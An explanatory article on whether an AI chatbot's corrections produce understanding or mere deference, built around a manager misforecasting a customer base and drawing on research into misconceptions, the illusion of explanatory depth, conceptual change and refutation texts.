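# Correcting a user's flawed mental model: understanding versus deference to an AI

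## What is the difference between correcting an answer and correcting a mental model?

People often ask an AI chatbot to check an argument built on numbers. Sometimes the arithmetic is right but the person's mental model, the working picture they use to predict and explain how something behaves, is flawed. The AI can correct the answer, which settles the case at hand, or try to correct the mental model, which would also help the person with later cases, when there may be no AI to ask. Teachers and psychologists studied this difference for decades before chatbots existed, so much of the evidence comes from classrooms.

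Suppose a firm has 10,000 customers. Monthly sign-ups have just fallen from 500 to 400, and 300 customers cancel each month. A manager writes to an AI that sign-ups are down 20%, so the customer base will shrink by 20%, to 8,000. The manager's arithmetic is right, but the customer base will keep growing because more people join each month than leave. The fall in sign-ups has only slowed growth from 200 customers a month to 100. At that rate, the firm will have 11,200 customers after a year.

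A mechanism is the causal or mathematical process that produces a result, and the manager has the wrong one in mind. A total changes by what enters minus what leaves, so with S sign-ups a month, the base after twelve months is 10,000 + 12 × (S − 300). The manager assumes instead that a total follows its inflow, a mistake that experiments on totals and flows have also found in well-educated adults. That assumption makes the base 10,000 × S/500. This formula leaves out cancellations, although the manager knew the figure and mentioned it. It also leaves out time, so it gives 8,000 without a date by which the base should get there.

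### Right answers from wrong mechanisms

Suppose sign-ups had fallen to 200 instead of 400. More people would then leave than join, so the base would shrink. The manager, using the same faulty rule, would have correctly predicted a decline, but to 4,000 after a year instead of the true figure of 8,800. Anyone who checked only the direction would have agreed with the manager and not noticed the faulty rule.

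| Monthly sign-ups after the change | Base by the manager's rule | Actual base after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,000 | 8,800 |
| 400 | 8,000 | 11,200 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 12,400 |
| 800 | 16,000 | 16,000 |

The rule predicts decline instead of growth only when sign-ups are between 300 and 500. At 800 sign-ups, the two formulas happen to give the same result, so a manager who doesn't know that cancellations matter would still forecast the exact number of customers at year-end.

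In *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, Erlwanger (1973) interviewed a twelve-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Benny's school used a programme in which children worked through set exercises alone and moved on once they scored at least 80% on a test. To multiply 0.7 by 0.5, Benny multiplied the digits, counted the decimal places in both numbers and wrote 0.35, which is correct. To add 0.3 and 0.4, he treated the decimal places the same way and wrote 0.07. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. Erlwanger blamed a testing system that rewarded right answers regardless of how pupils had reached them.

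Benny's case shows that answers can improve while the mental model behind them stays the same. He had been turning fractions into decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers, so that 2/10 became 1.2. After several weeks of remedial sessions and a five-week gap, he correctly wrote 29/10 as 2.9, but he still added 0.3 and 0.4 to get 0.07. He also added 3/10 and 4/10 to get 0.7. When Erlwanger showed him the two results side by side, he defended both, saying that the fraction problem had no decimals in it.

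Benny's case doesn't show how common such pupils are. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied 20,964 responses to 15 questions on Eedi, a school mathematics platform where pupils pick an answer and write a short reason for it. Expert raters had marked 343 responses as correct answers with flawed reasoning, or roughly one correct answer in forty. Two questions accounted for 71% of the 343. One asked for (−8) − (−5). A pupil who reasons that 8 minus 5 is 3, and that the negative signs make it −3, gets the right answer. The same reasoning gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. The other question asked for the missing number in A/10 = 9/15, and some pupils found the 6 by taking 3 from 9. The question 2y = 24 produced almost no cases, because misunderstanding the equation does not lead pupils to 12 by accident.

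So the wrong rule went undetected because of the particular numbers used. The one-in-forty rate comes from Eedi's diagnostic questions, in which each wrong option is tied to a known error. A firm's sign-up figures aren't chosen to expose a manager's mistake, so the Eedi rate is a poor guide to how often a business forecast is right for a bad reason.

### What counts as a misconception

A misconception is a wrong belief about a mechanism, distinguished mainly by the systematic errors it produces. In *Misconceptions Reconceived*, Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994) define the term in much the same way, by the regular pattern of errors an idea produces. They credit research on misconceptions with looking for sense in mistakes that earlier researchers had simply marked wrong.

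Different kinds of disagreement can produce the same message. Suppose the manager had written only, "Sign-ups are down to 400 and we're in trouble." One manager who wrote that might have subtracted the wrong way round and got −100, a slip that a second look would fix. Another might believe that 450 customers cancel each month, and would understand how the base changes but need one number corrected. A third might know that the firm is adding 100 customers a month and think that far too few to justify the sales budget, which is a disagreement about what the firm should want, with no error to correct. The manager in the example had every number needed but would go wrong again next month with new ones.

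How to correct a user depends on whether they lack a piece of knowledge or hold ideas that conflict with the correct account, a distinction Chi (2013) draws in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*. Supplying the missing knowledge is enough for users who lack it. Users with conflicting ideas need conceptual change, a reorganisation of their ideas that replaces or overrides the misconception.

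*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collected threads from the question-and-answer sites Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange in which someone had pointed out that the asker wanted help with a mistaken solution and had lost sight of the real problem. The largest share of these askers, between 43% and 59%, had fixed on a wrong approach. Between 25% and 32% lacked a concept they needed. Only 10% to 16% had false beliefs about how something works, the category closest to misconceptions in the sense used here. These shares come from questions that experts had already flagged as misguided, mostly about programming, so they may not hold for arguments about customers and budgets. They do suggest that an AI that responded to every misguided question by explaining how something works would often fail to address the asker's actual mistake.

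Smith and colleagues argue that most misconceptions are useful ideas that people have stretched too far, rather than rubbish that a teacher must clear away. Pupils who compare decimals by ignoring the point, for instance, are applying a rule that works for whole numbers. (The rule correctly puts 3.671 above 3.4, so it is another wrong method that can pass a test.) The manager's rule also works in some settings. If a firm has 10,000 customers and loses 5% of them every month, 500 monthly sign-ups hold the base steady. If sign-ups drop permanently to 400, the base shrinks until only 400 customers leave each month, which happens at 8,000. A 20% fall in sign-ups eventually produces a 20% smaller base. A manager who had worked at such a firm would have seen the rule come true, and would have some reason to resist an AI that called it nonsense.

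### Three replies, and where they can leave the user

An AI could reply to the manager's original message with just the answer: "No, the base will grow. If cancellations stay at 300 a month, you'll have about 11,200 customers in a year."

It could explain the error: "The base will grow, to about 11,200 in a year. Your 20% is the fall in sign-ups, which are only the people coming in. The total changes by the people coming in minus the people leaving, which is 400 minus 300, so you gain 100 a month. Sign-ups would have to drop below 300 before the base started to shrink."

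Or it could hold back the answer and ask, "Say you start the month with 10,000 customers, 400 people join and 300 leave. How many do you have at the end of the month?" The manager will work out 10,100 unaided, which contradicts the idea that the customer base is shrinking.

The question has to use numbers for which the two mechanisms give different results. Had sign-ups fallen to 200, asking the manager to work through the month would have given 9,900, a decline, just as the manager expected. The AI would then need to ask about another case, such as 400 sign-ups, or steady sign-ups with cancellations doubled. *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) proposes this type of follow-up question, a similar problem on which the suspected wrong rule fails. The proposal follows examiners' old practice of marking the answer and the method separately, and uses the follow-up when a pupil's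 answer is right but the method is in doubt. No pupils have yet answered the generated questions, so the idea is sensible but untested.

Any of these replies may leave the manager unconvinced, but the bare answer seems especially likely to, since it contradicts the 20% argument without addressing it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that people should normally defer to an AI with a proven record in the field, but should hold back when they have reasons of their own that the AI plausibly did not consider. To the manager, the 20% argument looks like such a reason, and nothing in the bare answer shows that the AI considered it.

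The manager may also accept the new figure because the AI gave it. This is deference, which means accepting a conclusion because of who or what supplied it, without being able to derive or check it. There is generally nothing wrong with that. As Lange points out, people trust doctors, lawyers and auditors every day with little or no grasp of their reasons. The manager who defers puts the correct figure, 11,200, in the plan, but would have put in 12,100 if the AI had given that figure by mistake.

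Or the manager may come away understanding the answer, able to explain why it holds and to work out what changes when conditions change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and predict how a change in one part will affect the others. Next quarter, sign-ups might recover to 500 a month while cancellations rise to 600. A manager who understands would see that the firm is now losing 100 customers a month. One who merely deferred would still be using the old rule, and would expect the best year yet because sign-ups are up 25%.

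Either reply, the bare answer or the explanation, can produce either deference or understanding. A manager told only that the base will grow may wonder why, look at the 400 and the 300 again, and work out the reason. A person can also take an explanation on trust. The philosopher Alison Hills, whose view the encyclopedia sets out, observes that someone can accept "this is so because of that" on another's word and have only a dim sense of how the two halves connect. The manager could repeat to colleagues that the total depends on people coming in minus people leaving and still be unable to use the idea.

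People can also fit a true statement into a wrong mental model. Chi describes students who believe that blood runs in a single loop from the heart to the body and back, and that the heart supplies the oxygen. They read that the heart's right side sends blood to the lungs, while its left side supplies the rest of the body. This contradicts their model, but they don't notice because they assume that the lungs, like any other organ, receive oxygen from the blood. They learn the new facts but still believe in a single loop. Similarly, the manager could accept that the base will grow but assume that the drop in sign-ups takes a while to have an effect, and that the fall to 8,000 will come the year after.

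Telling the states apart takes some kind of test, because the manager can't be relied on to report which one they are in. People can feel that they understand something when they don't. The encyclopedia cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often think they know how a helicopter gains lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer the way knowledge does. A teacher can explain diabetes correctly and the class may still not see how the facts fit together. In Stephen Grimm's counterexample, a person arrives late and says "traffic", and the listener immediately understands. On this view, the listener can do so because they already have the right concepts. If that is correct, one sentence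 of explanation might be enough for a manager who already thinks of a bank balance as deposits minus withdrawals, while much the same sentence might not help a manager who has never thought of any total that way.

Any of the three replies could plausibly leave a person unconvinced, deferring or understanding, so we need evidence on which outcome each reply tends to produce and how that depends on what the person already knows. The replies also take different amounts of time. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested versions of all three on adults learning to set up equations, and the questioning took nearly twice as long as the others. We therefore also need evidence on whether the understanding is worth the extra time.

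## How can you tell whether someone understands or is deferring?

A test that separates understanding from deference has to measure something only a person who understands can do. Philosophers have tried to say what that is.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he knows the cause but doesn't understand why the house burned down. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, doubts that people distinguish the two so neatly in ordinary speech. Someone in the boy's position could just as naturally say he understands that the house burned down because of the wiring, and so understands why it burned down, but doesn't understand how the fire started.

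A tester can avoid the argument over words by looking at what the boy can do. He can name the cause, but he couldn't work out that cutting off the electricity would have prevented the fire. Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities of this kind, and Boyd (2015), in *Testifying Understanding*, quotes six of them. Suppose the fact is that the base will grow and the reason is that 400 people join each month while 300 leave. A manager who understands can then:

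- follow someone else's explanation of why the base will grow
- explain it in their own words
- conclude from the 400 and the 300 that the base will grow
- draw the right conclusion from similar figures, such as 500 joining and 600 leaving
- give the reason when told that the base is growing
- give the right reason for a similar fact, such as a base that shrinks while sign-ups rise

A manager who is relying only on the AI's word can still do four of these passably. The AI's explanation included both the fact and the reason, so a manager with a good memory can get from one to the other. The two abilities that involve similar cases are harder to fake because the AI never discussed those cases.

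Linda Zagzebski, like Burnyeat, doubts that a speaker's words can themselves produce these abilities, and thinks a teacher can at best recreate the conditions in which understanding tends to arise. Boyd agrees that nobody can grasp a connection for someone else but, like Grimm, argues that a hearer with the right background grasps it simply by taking in the words. For example, a student who can already factor expressions with two terms can understand how to factor those with three after getting a little new information. Boyd describes such understanding as easy for a particular person. Hazlett adds that acquiring even plain knowledge from a speaker takes work, since the hearer needs the right concepts and must judge whether the speaker is credible.

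If the hearer's background matters this much, a researcher can't tell from the transcript whether the manager understood, however good the AI's explanation was. The researcher has to test the manager, preferably both before and after the conversation, since some managers will already have understood.

### What a deferring manager could still pass

Many studies of false beliefs measure a correction's success by asking people how strongly they believe a claim before and after it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the manager's belief that the base will grow might rise from 10 to 95. Complete trust in the AI is enough to cause that change. A manager who understands might stop at 80, after noticing that the forecast depends on cancellations staying at 300.

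Asking someone to repeat the answer tests only their memory. It can also fail people who understand, since a manager who has forgotten the figure of 11,200 may still know how to work it out.

An explanation in the manager's own words reveals more. "It'll grow because 20% isn't a big enough drop" would show that the manager is still looking only at sign-ups and has attached the new answer to the old idea. But someone with a good memory can rephrase the AI's explanation without being able to use it, and a marker who is looking for a mention of people joining and leaving will find one.

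A near-identical problem might change sign-ups from 400 to 420, which makes the base 11,440 after a year. A manager who kept the AI's formula can get this answer by substituting the new number. Benny, the pupil in Erlwanger's study, similarly multiplied decimals correctly using a rule that he then misapplied to addition.

"Will the base grow?" is a poor test question because the AI has already answered it. A better one is "How many sign-ups a month would keep the base steady?" The correct answer is 300, the number of people who leave each month, whereas the manager's old rule gives 500, the level from which sign-ups fell. This question can distinguish a manager who understands from one who accepted the bare answer but kept the old rule. It is useless after the longer explanation, because the AI ended that by telling the manager that the base would shrink if sign-ups dropped below 300. Even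 after the bare answer, a manager might guess 300 because it is one of the few numbers in the conversation.

A tester can check for understanding by asking for a number that nobody has mentioned. For example, the tester could ask how many monthly sign-ups would take the base from 10,000 to 13,000 in a year if cancellations rise to 350 a month. The base has to gain 250 a month, so the answer is 600. The old rule gives 650.

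A manager who had memorised the formula could still reach 600 with a little algebra. Suppose, then, that 3% of customers cancel each month instead of a fixed 300. That is still 300 people in the first month, but the number leaving rises as the customer base grows. The firm ends the year with about 11,020 customers instead of 11,200. A manager who understands why the formula worked can tell, without calculating anything, that the total will fall short of 11,200. One who only has the formula is likely to give 11,200 again.

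Transfer problems differ from the problem the person practised on, and can also be about another subject. Suppose a government cuts its yearly borrowing from 500 billion to 400 billion and repays 300 billion a year. Its debt still rises by 100 billion a year, although under the old rule it should fall by a fifth. Solving this problem is strong evidence of understanding. Failing it is weaker evidence of deference, because a manager may understand the customer problem and not notice that debt works the same way. Researchers should therefore report how much their test problems differ from the practice problem. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a test for people who have used AI to check claims. Its problems range from the same subject with similar evidence to a different subject that needs the same strategy.

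People also have to take the test without the AI. Otherwise it measures what the person and the AI can do together. Trattner cites a working paper by Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. They estimated that after students took up AI, their homework scores rose while their closed-book exam scores fell. The study was not a randomised experiment, so the size of the effect depends on the researchers' assumptions, but anyone who had looked only at the homework would have concluded that the students were learning more.

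Waiting a week or two before the test helps to exclude ideas that people remember only briefly, but the problem also needs to be new. If the manager is asked again whether the base will grow, they can defer by remembering that the AI said yes.

Finally, the same AI could later give the manager a wrong answer, such as that the base will grow when 500 people join each month and 600 leave. A manager who defers will accept this, and so will one who still uses the old rule. Rejecting it doesn't prove understanding, since a manager who distrusts the AI would reject its correct answers too. Researchers therefore need to mix wrong answers with right ones and see whether people can tell them apart. Even then, some managers who understand the mechanism will accept a wrong answer because they didn't check it. The test shows whether people use their understanding, which matters in practice, but a failure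 doesn't show that they have none.

### Measuring improvement

Once researchers have a good test, they need a way to express how much people improved. Studies of physics teaching often use Hake's normalised gain:

g = (post − pre)/(100 − pre)

Here pre and post are the average percentage scores before and after teaching, so g is the fraction of the possible improvement that a class achieved. A class that goes from 40% to 70% has gained 30 of the 60 points available, so its g is 0.5.

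Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, used it in an experiment with university physics students. One group talked to an AI about the questions they had got wrong, and a control group talked to one about the history of physics. The final test was the multiple-choice Force Concept Inventory, whose wrong options match common misconceptions.

| Group | Before | After | Points gained | g |
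|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics history | 51.5% | 62.7% | 11.2 | 11.2/48.5 = 0.23 |
| Discussed own errors | 50.7% | 73.2% | 22.5 | 22.5/49.3 = 0.46 |

The control group gained half as many points as the other group without discussing any physics problems. Its members may have benefited from the practice, or from having seen the final test two months earlier. The first test was also a new version written by the researchers, so it may have been harder. Without a control group, the whole gain of 0.46 would have seemed to come from the AI.

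Weijers and colleagues report gains of 27.6% and 47.9%, which don't match what the formula gives for these averages. They may have averaged each student's own gain, which can produce a very different result. Suppose one student goes from 50 to 75, a gain of 0.5, and another drops from 90 to 80, a gain of −1 because only ten points were available. The average of their gains is −0.25, but their average score rose from 70 to 77.5, a gain of 0.25. The formula also divides by zero for a student who starts at 100. Weijers and colleagues themselves warn about these problems with individual scores and recommend using class averages.

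Even with class averages, ten extra points give a normalised gain of 0.125 for a class that starts at 20% and 0.5 for one that starts at 80%, though nobody has shown that the second class learned four times as much. Many studies instead report the difference between two groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. An effect of 0.5 SD means that one group's average score was half a standard deviation higher than the other's. Converting a normalised gain into SDs requires knowing the spread. Both measures also depend on the quality of the test. If people can answer the questions from memory, a large gain shows only that they remember more.

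### Why not just ask people whether they understand?

Asking managers whether they now see why the base is growing would be much easier but unreliable. People tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, as Keil found with helicopters and bicycles. Keil and fellow psychologist Leonid Rozenblit named this the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how each step caused the next. They then tried a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings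 fell after they had tried to explain.

People overrate some kinds of knowledge more than others. The illusion was much smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and for the plots of films. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that it was absent for procedures such as cooking pasta. The manager in the customer example knows the facts (400 sign-ups and 300 cancellations) and how to work out a percentage. Justified confidence about those may make it harder to notice that knowledge of the mechanism is missing.

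One explanation for the illusion is that people mistake being able to use something for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it. A manager who reads the sign-up figures every Monday could easily make the same mistake about the customer base.

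An explanation from an AI may lead people to overestimate their understanding. Learners are especially likely to do this when someone has just explained something to them, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. People may also mistake what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that this illusion will grow as such help becomes easier to get, and suggests that trust in the source's authority could add to it. This is more a plausible forecast than a finding, but it gives a researcher good reason to doubt a manager who says, "Yes, I get it now."

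Asking people to explain something can weaken their illusion of understanding it, provided they are asked how it works. In the experiments reported in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asking people to explain in detail how a policy would work lowered their estimates of their own understanding and moderated their views. Asking them to list reasons for supporting or opposing it had neither effect. So a tester should ask the manager to describe what happens to the base over a month, rather than "Why do you think it will grow?", which the manager could reasonably answer with "because the AI checked the figures."

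People can lose confidence without finding the fault in their thinking. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which people who had tried to explain one thing then claimed to know less about others. Trying to explain a zipper, for example, made them less sure that they knew how snow forms. They can't have discovered a gap in their knowledge of snow by thinking about zippers, so at least part of the drop must be a general loss of confidence. The explanation someone gives is better evidence of their understanding than how they feel about it afterwards.

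### Testing what remains after the AI has gone

Trattner's proposal combines several of the stronger measures into one procedure. Its subject is epistemic transfer, defined as the effect of earlier AI-assisted checking on how well people later judge new claims without the AI, compared with having spent the time on something else. Everyone begins by judging some claims unaided. The researcher then randomly assigns people to one of four activities:

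- The AI gives its verdict and explanation at once.
- The AI shows the evidence, and people commit to a judgement before seeing its verdict.
- People check similar claims without AI.
- People do an unrelated task that takes as long.

After perhaps 7 to 14 days, all four groups judge new claims without AI help. Trattner's "epistemic transfer effect" is an AI group's average score on this test minus a comparison group's. A separate test, straight after practice, measures the "tool-removal cost". The researcher randomly gives or withholds the AI on new claims, then subtracts the unaided score from the aided one. Despite its name, the result measures how much the AI helps at that moment, not whether anyone has lost a skill.

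In Trattner's hypothetical example, the delayed scores are 70% after practice with the AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after no practice. Having the AI available adds 20 points. The transfer effect is 10 points compared with no practice and zero compared with practising alone, so people learned something from using the AI, but no more than they would have learned by doing the checking themselves. A study with only the no-practice group for comparison could make the AI seem good for learning, while one with only the group that practised alone could make it seem useless.

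Nobody appears to have run the full protocol yet. Trattner illustrates it with part of a study that randomly assigned 552 US adults to one of the two AI activities or to practice with sources. The study had no group without practice, so it can't show whether anyone learned anything. After a median of eight days, 474 people returned to judge sixteen new health claims. Those who had committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict did no better than those who had seen the verdict first. Their odds of a correct judgement were 0.79 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.62 to just over 1, so the difference may be due to chance.

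In the same study's test straight after practice, the verdict-first group was 88.6% accurate with the AI and 69.2% accurate without it. Some of that large gap may be due to tiredness, because the aided claims always came before the unaided ones. The AI was also always right, so the results can't show whether people would have noticed a mistake.

The protocol would need some changes to test mental models, because people can get better at judging whether health claims are true without being able to explain why. For the manager, the delayed test would need problems like the one about 3% cancellations, which can't be solved just by remembering the AI's answer or formula.

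The table below ranks the measures by how hard it is to pass them while deferring, starting with the easiest.

| Measure | Example for the manager | Could a deferring manager pass? | Evidence of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rating | How sure are you that the base will grow? | Yes, by trusting the AI | None |
| Self-report | Do you see why it will grow? | Yes, and sincerely | None |
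| Repeating the answer | What will the base be in a year? | Yes, from memory | None |
| Explanation in own words | What happens to the base over a month? | Often, by rephrasing the AI | Weak |
| Near-identical problem | What if 420 people join each month? | Often, by reusing a formula | Weak |
| Resistance to a wrong answer, with right ones mixed in | 500 join, 600 leave, and the AI predicts growth | Seldom | Fairly strong, though people who understand may fail to check |
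| Transfer problem, unaided | What if 3% of customers cancel each month? | Seldom | Strong |
| Transfer problem, unaided and delayed | A new problem of this kind, a week or two later | Very seldom | Strongest |

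## Why do wrong ideas survive a correct answer?

People often return to a wrong idea after a correction. A manager can learn why the customer base will grow, pass a test that afternoon and be using the old rule again a month later. Theories of conceptual change are attempts to explain what a correction must do to last, and they differ on what kind of thing the old idea is.

### What does a correction have to change?

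One of the best-known theories of conceptual change, by Posner, Strike, Hewson and Gertzog (1982), treats a learner much like a scientist deciding whether to give up a theory. As Yazbec, Borovsky and Kaschak (2019) summarise it in *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, the learner has to become dissatisfied with the old idea, and the new idea has to be intelligible, plausible and fruitful (helpful in explaining things).

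By these standards, the bare answer is a poor correction because it gives the manager no reason to be dissatisfied with the old rule and no rule to replace it. An AI could create dissatisfaction by pointing out that the old rule predicts a fall to 8,000 even if nobody cancels, which is impossible. The correct rule is intelligible to anyone who can subtract, plausible to a manager who compares it with a bank balance, and fruitful because the manager can use it to answer questions that the old rule gets wrong.

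Chi argues that some misconceptions persist because people have put a process in the wrong category. For example, students may think of heat as a substance that passes from a hot pan to a cold hand, when it is really a transfer of energy between moving particles. They then interpret each new fact about heat as a fact about the substance. A teacher has to introduce the right category before correcting this kind of misconception can work. The manager's misconception is probably not of this kind, since customers really are separate things that arrive, stay and leave. Chi's theory therefore suggests the manager's misconception should be fairly easy to correct.

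According to Stella Vosniadou's "framework theory", children start school with beliefs that come from everyday experience and fit together fairly well (Skopeliti, Kyriakopoulou and Androutsopoulou, 2025, *Changing Pre-Service Teachers' Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning*). A new fact may conflict with several of these beliefs at once, so change is slow, and children often distort the fact to make it fit. A child who believes that the ground is flat and hears that the Earth is round may picture a disc. The theory predicts that corrections will often produce hybrids like this, such as a manager's belief that the fall to 8,000 has only been delayed.

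Andrea diSessa thinks that people's intuitions are seldom organised enough to count as a theory. They are small, loosely connected ideas drawn from experience, each of which works in some situations. The manager's might be "fewer people coming in means a smaller total". If two firms start with the same number of customers and lose the same number, the one with fewer sign-ups will indeed end up smaller. The manager's mistake is using this idea to compare one firm's future with its present. On diSessa's view, the AI should leave the intuition in place and show where it applies. With 400 sign-ups a month instead of 500, the firm will have fewer customers in a year than it would have had, but more than it has now.

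### Do people have wrong theories or loose fragments?

Vosniadou and diSessa give conflicting advice about corrections. If the manager has a coherent theory, as Vosniadou's view would suggest, the AI should confront it directly and expect the same mistake in every problem about totals. If the manager has a collection of fragments, as diSessa's view would suggest, the AI should build on them, and may find that the manager gets problems about debt right but problems about customers wrong.

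Researchers can check whether people make the same mistake across problems. Benny, for example, got the same sum wrong in decimals and right in fractions. Skopeliti and colleagues gave 160 trainee teachers a questionnaire about learning and found that many held conflicting beliefs, agreeing with both traditional teacher-led lessons and approaches that put students in charge of their own learning.

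Such inconsistency fits the idea of fragments, but it also fits Vosniadou's theory, which allows conflicting beliefs to coexist while someone is partway through a change. Benny and the trainees may have been partway through one, since they had already had years of teaching. A better test would use people who have had no teaching on the topic. Their mistakes should be consistent if Vosniadou is right and scattered if diSessa is. The answer may also differ between topics, because children see evidence every day that the ground is flat, whereas a manager may never have thought much about how totals change.

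### Old ideas remain after people learn better ones

If learning a scientific theory meant rebuilding the old one, the old one should no longer exist to interfere. In *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), 65 university students judged 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements covered ten subjects, including fractions, germs, evolution and mechanics. Intuition and science agree on half of the statements and disagree on the other half. With fractions, for example, they disagree when the intuitive rule that bigger numbers make a bigger fraction gives the wrong answer.

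| Statement | Intuitive verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 12/13 is greater than 1/13 | True | True |
| 1/17 is greater than 16/17 | False | False |
| 1/17 is greater than 1/9 | True | False |
| 1/13 is greater than 1/30 | False | True |

Shtulman and Valcarcel found that, across ten subject areas, students were right on average about 84% of the statements on which intuition and science agree and 63% of those on which they conflict. Students were also slower on the conflicting statements in every area, although in two the difference could have been due to chance. The difference was largest for fractions, where they took 4.1 seconds on conflicting statements and 3.5 on the others. Students were still slower when only correct answers were counted, so even those who got the right answer seem to have had to overcome the wrong one first.

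The size of the delay is less certain. Shtulman and Valcarcel give an average of 441 milliseconds, but their figures for the ten subjects average 338. They also conclude that the delay was longer in subjects that people usually master later, such as evolution and mechanics, but their subject-by-subject figures show the reverse. The delay was about 300 milliseconds for those subjects and 376 for subjects that people master earlier, such as fractions and germs. The experiment is good evidence that there is a delay, but not that it is longer for ideas learned later.

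Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger study in 2012, which tested 150 students on 200 statements of the same kind, according to Scientific American. The study concluded that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" people's first intuitions, as quoted by Occidental College, where Shtulman taught.

Some of the delay may come from the statements themselves. "Cold pennies are denser than hot pennies" is a stranger sentence than one comparing steel with foam, and people may take longer to judge it for that reason alone. The fraction statements all look alike, but comparing 1/13 with 1/30 may be harder than comparing 12/13 with 1/13.

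Shtulman and Valcarcel also cite two findings that are harder to explain in this way. Young children often deny that plants are alive, and Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) found that even biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik (2007) found that adults with Alzheimer's disease accepted explanations that young children also accept, such as that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink. Healthy adults of the same age rejected these explanations, so the childhood idea had apparently survived for decades after the patients learned it was wrong.

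A manager who has understood the correction may therefore still think of the 20% rule first, especially in a hurry. A relapse doesn't prove that the manager never understood. A correction probably won't erase the old rule, but a good one would make the manager more likely to think of the right rule when it matters.

### Why naming the error might help

A refutation is a correction that states the misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the right account. *Debunking myths in medical education* (De Bruin, 2019) gives the usual pattern: some people think X, this is not true, and the evidence supports Y, then a detailed explanation of Y.

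*Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* (Versteeg, van Loon and colleagues, 2020) describes how many people think that blood slows down where a vessel narrows, just as cars slow down where a road narrows. In fact the blood speeds up, because it is a liquid that can't be compressed and the same volume has to get through the narrow section in the same time. If the area of the opening halves, the speed doubles. A text that gave only this rule would be correct, but a reader thinking of traffic might not see what was wrong with the comparison.

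The main explanation for why refutation should work is that it makes people think of the wrong idea and the right one at the same time. The psychologists Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien developed this into the Knowledge Revision Components framework. It assumes, much as Shtulman and Valcarcel found, that information stays in long-term memory once it is there. Reading about the misconception brings it to mind, and reading the correct account immediately afterwards lets the reader notice the conflict. If the explanation is good, the correct idea becomes more likely than the misconception to come to mind next time. Without the refutation, readers may miss the conflict, as Chi's students did when they read how blood circulates.

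Repeating a false claim could also make it more familiar and so more believable. Researchers once worried a good deal about such "backfire effects". *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) reports that later evidence suggests these effects are rare and small, and its own review found no sign that they were widespread.

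### How much does refutation help?

In *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, Schroeder and Kucera (2022) combined 44 comparisons between people who read a refutation and people who got the same general information in another form, usually a textbook-style passage. Across 3,869 people, those who read the refutation scored 0.41 SD higher. Refutations are often longer than ordinary texts, but the advantage was 0.45 SD when their lengths differed by less than 10%, so extra reading doesn't seem to be the reason.

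Danielson and colleagues analysed 76 studies with 10,265 people and got similar results. On average, people who read a refutation scored 0.37 SD higher afterwards than people who read the ordinary text, and improved by 0.36 SD more. The first difference would put the average reader of a refutation above about 64% of the people who read the ordinary text. Both figures measure the benefit of adding a refutation to an explanation, so they don't show how much better either would be than a bare answer.

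Both averages may be a little high, since researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments. When Schroeder and Kucera adjusted for this, their estimate fell to 0.28 SD. They found an effect of 0.45 in journal articles but only 0.11 in dissertations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Danielson and colleagues looked harder for unpublished work and found a smaller gap, with averages of 0.39 in published studies and 0.31 in unpublished ones. It seems reasonable to expect an effect of about 0.3 SD.

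Danielson and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent because none of the 26 features they examined, such as readers' education or the subject of the text, explained why some studies found larger effects than others. But the effects varied so widely that, by their estimate, the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26 SD. Refutation helps on average, but nobody can yet predict when it will help a lot and when it will fail.

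A higher score also doesn't always mean that someone's mental model has changed. Danielson and colleagues point out that a person can stop believing that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility and still know nothing more about viruses or fertility. Correcting a misconception about the greenhouse effect is more likely to change how someone thinks the climate works, because the misconception is about the mechanism. The manager's rule is also about a mechanism, but the manager could reject it on the AI's word without adopting a better rule.

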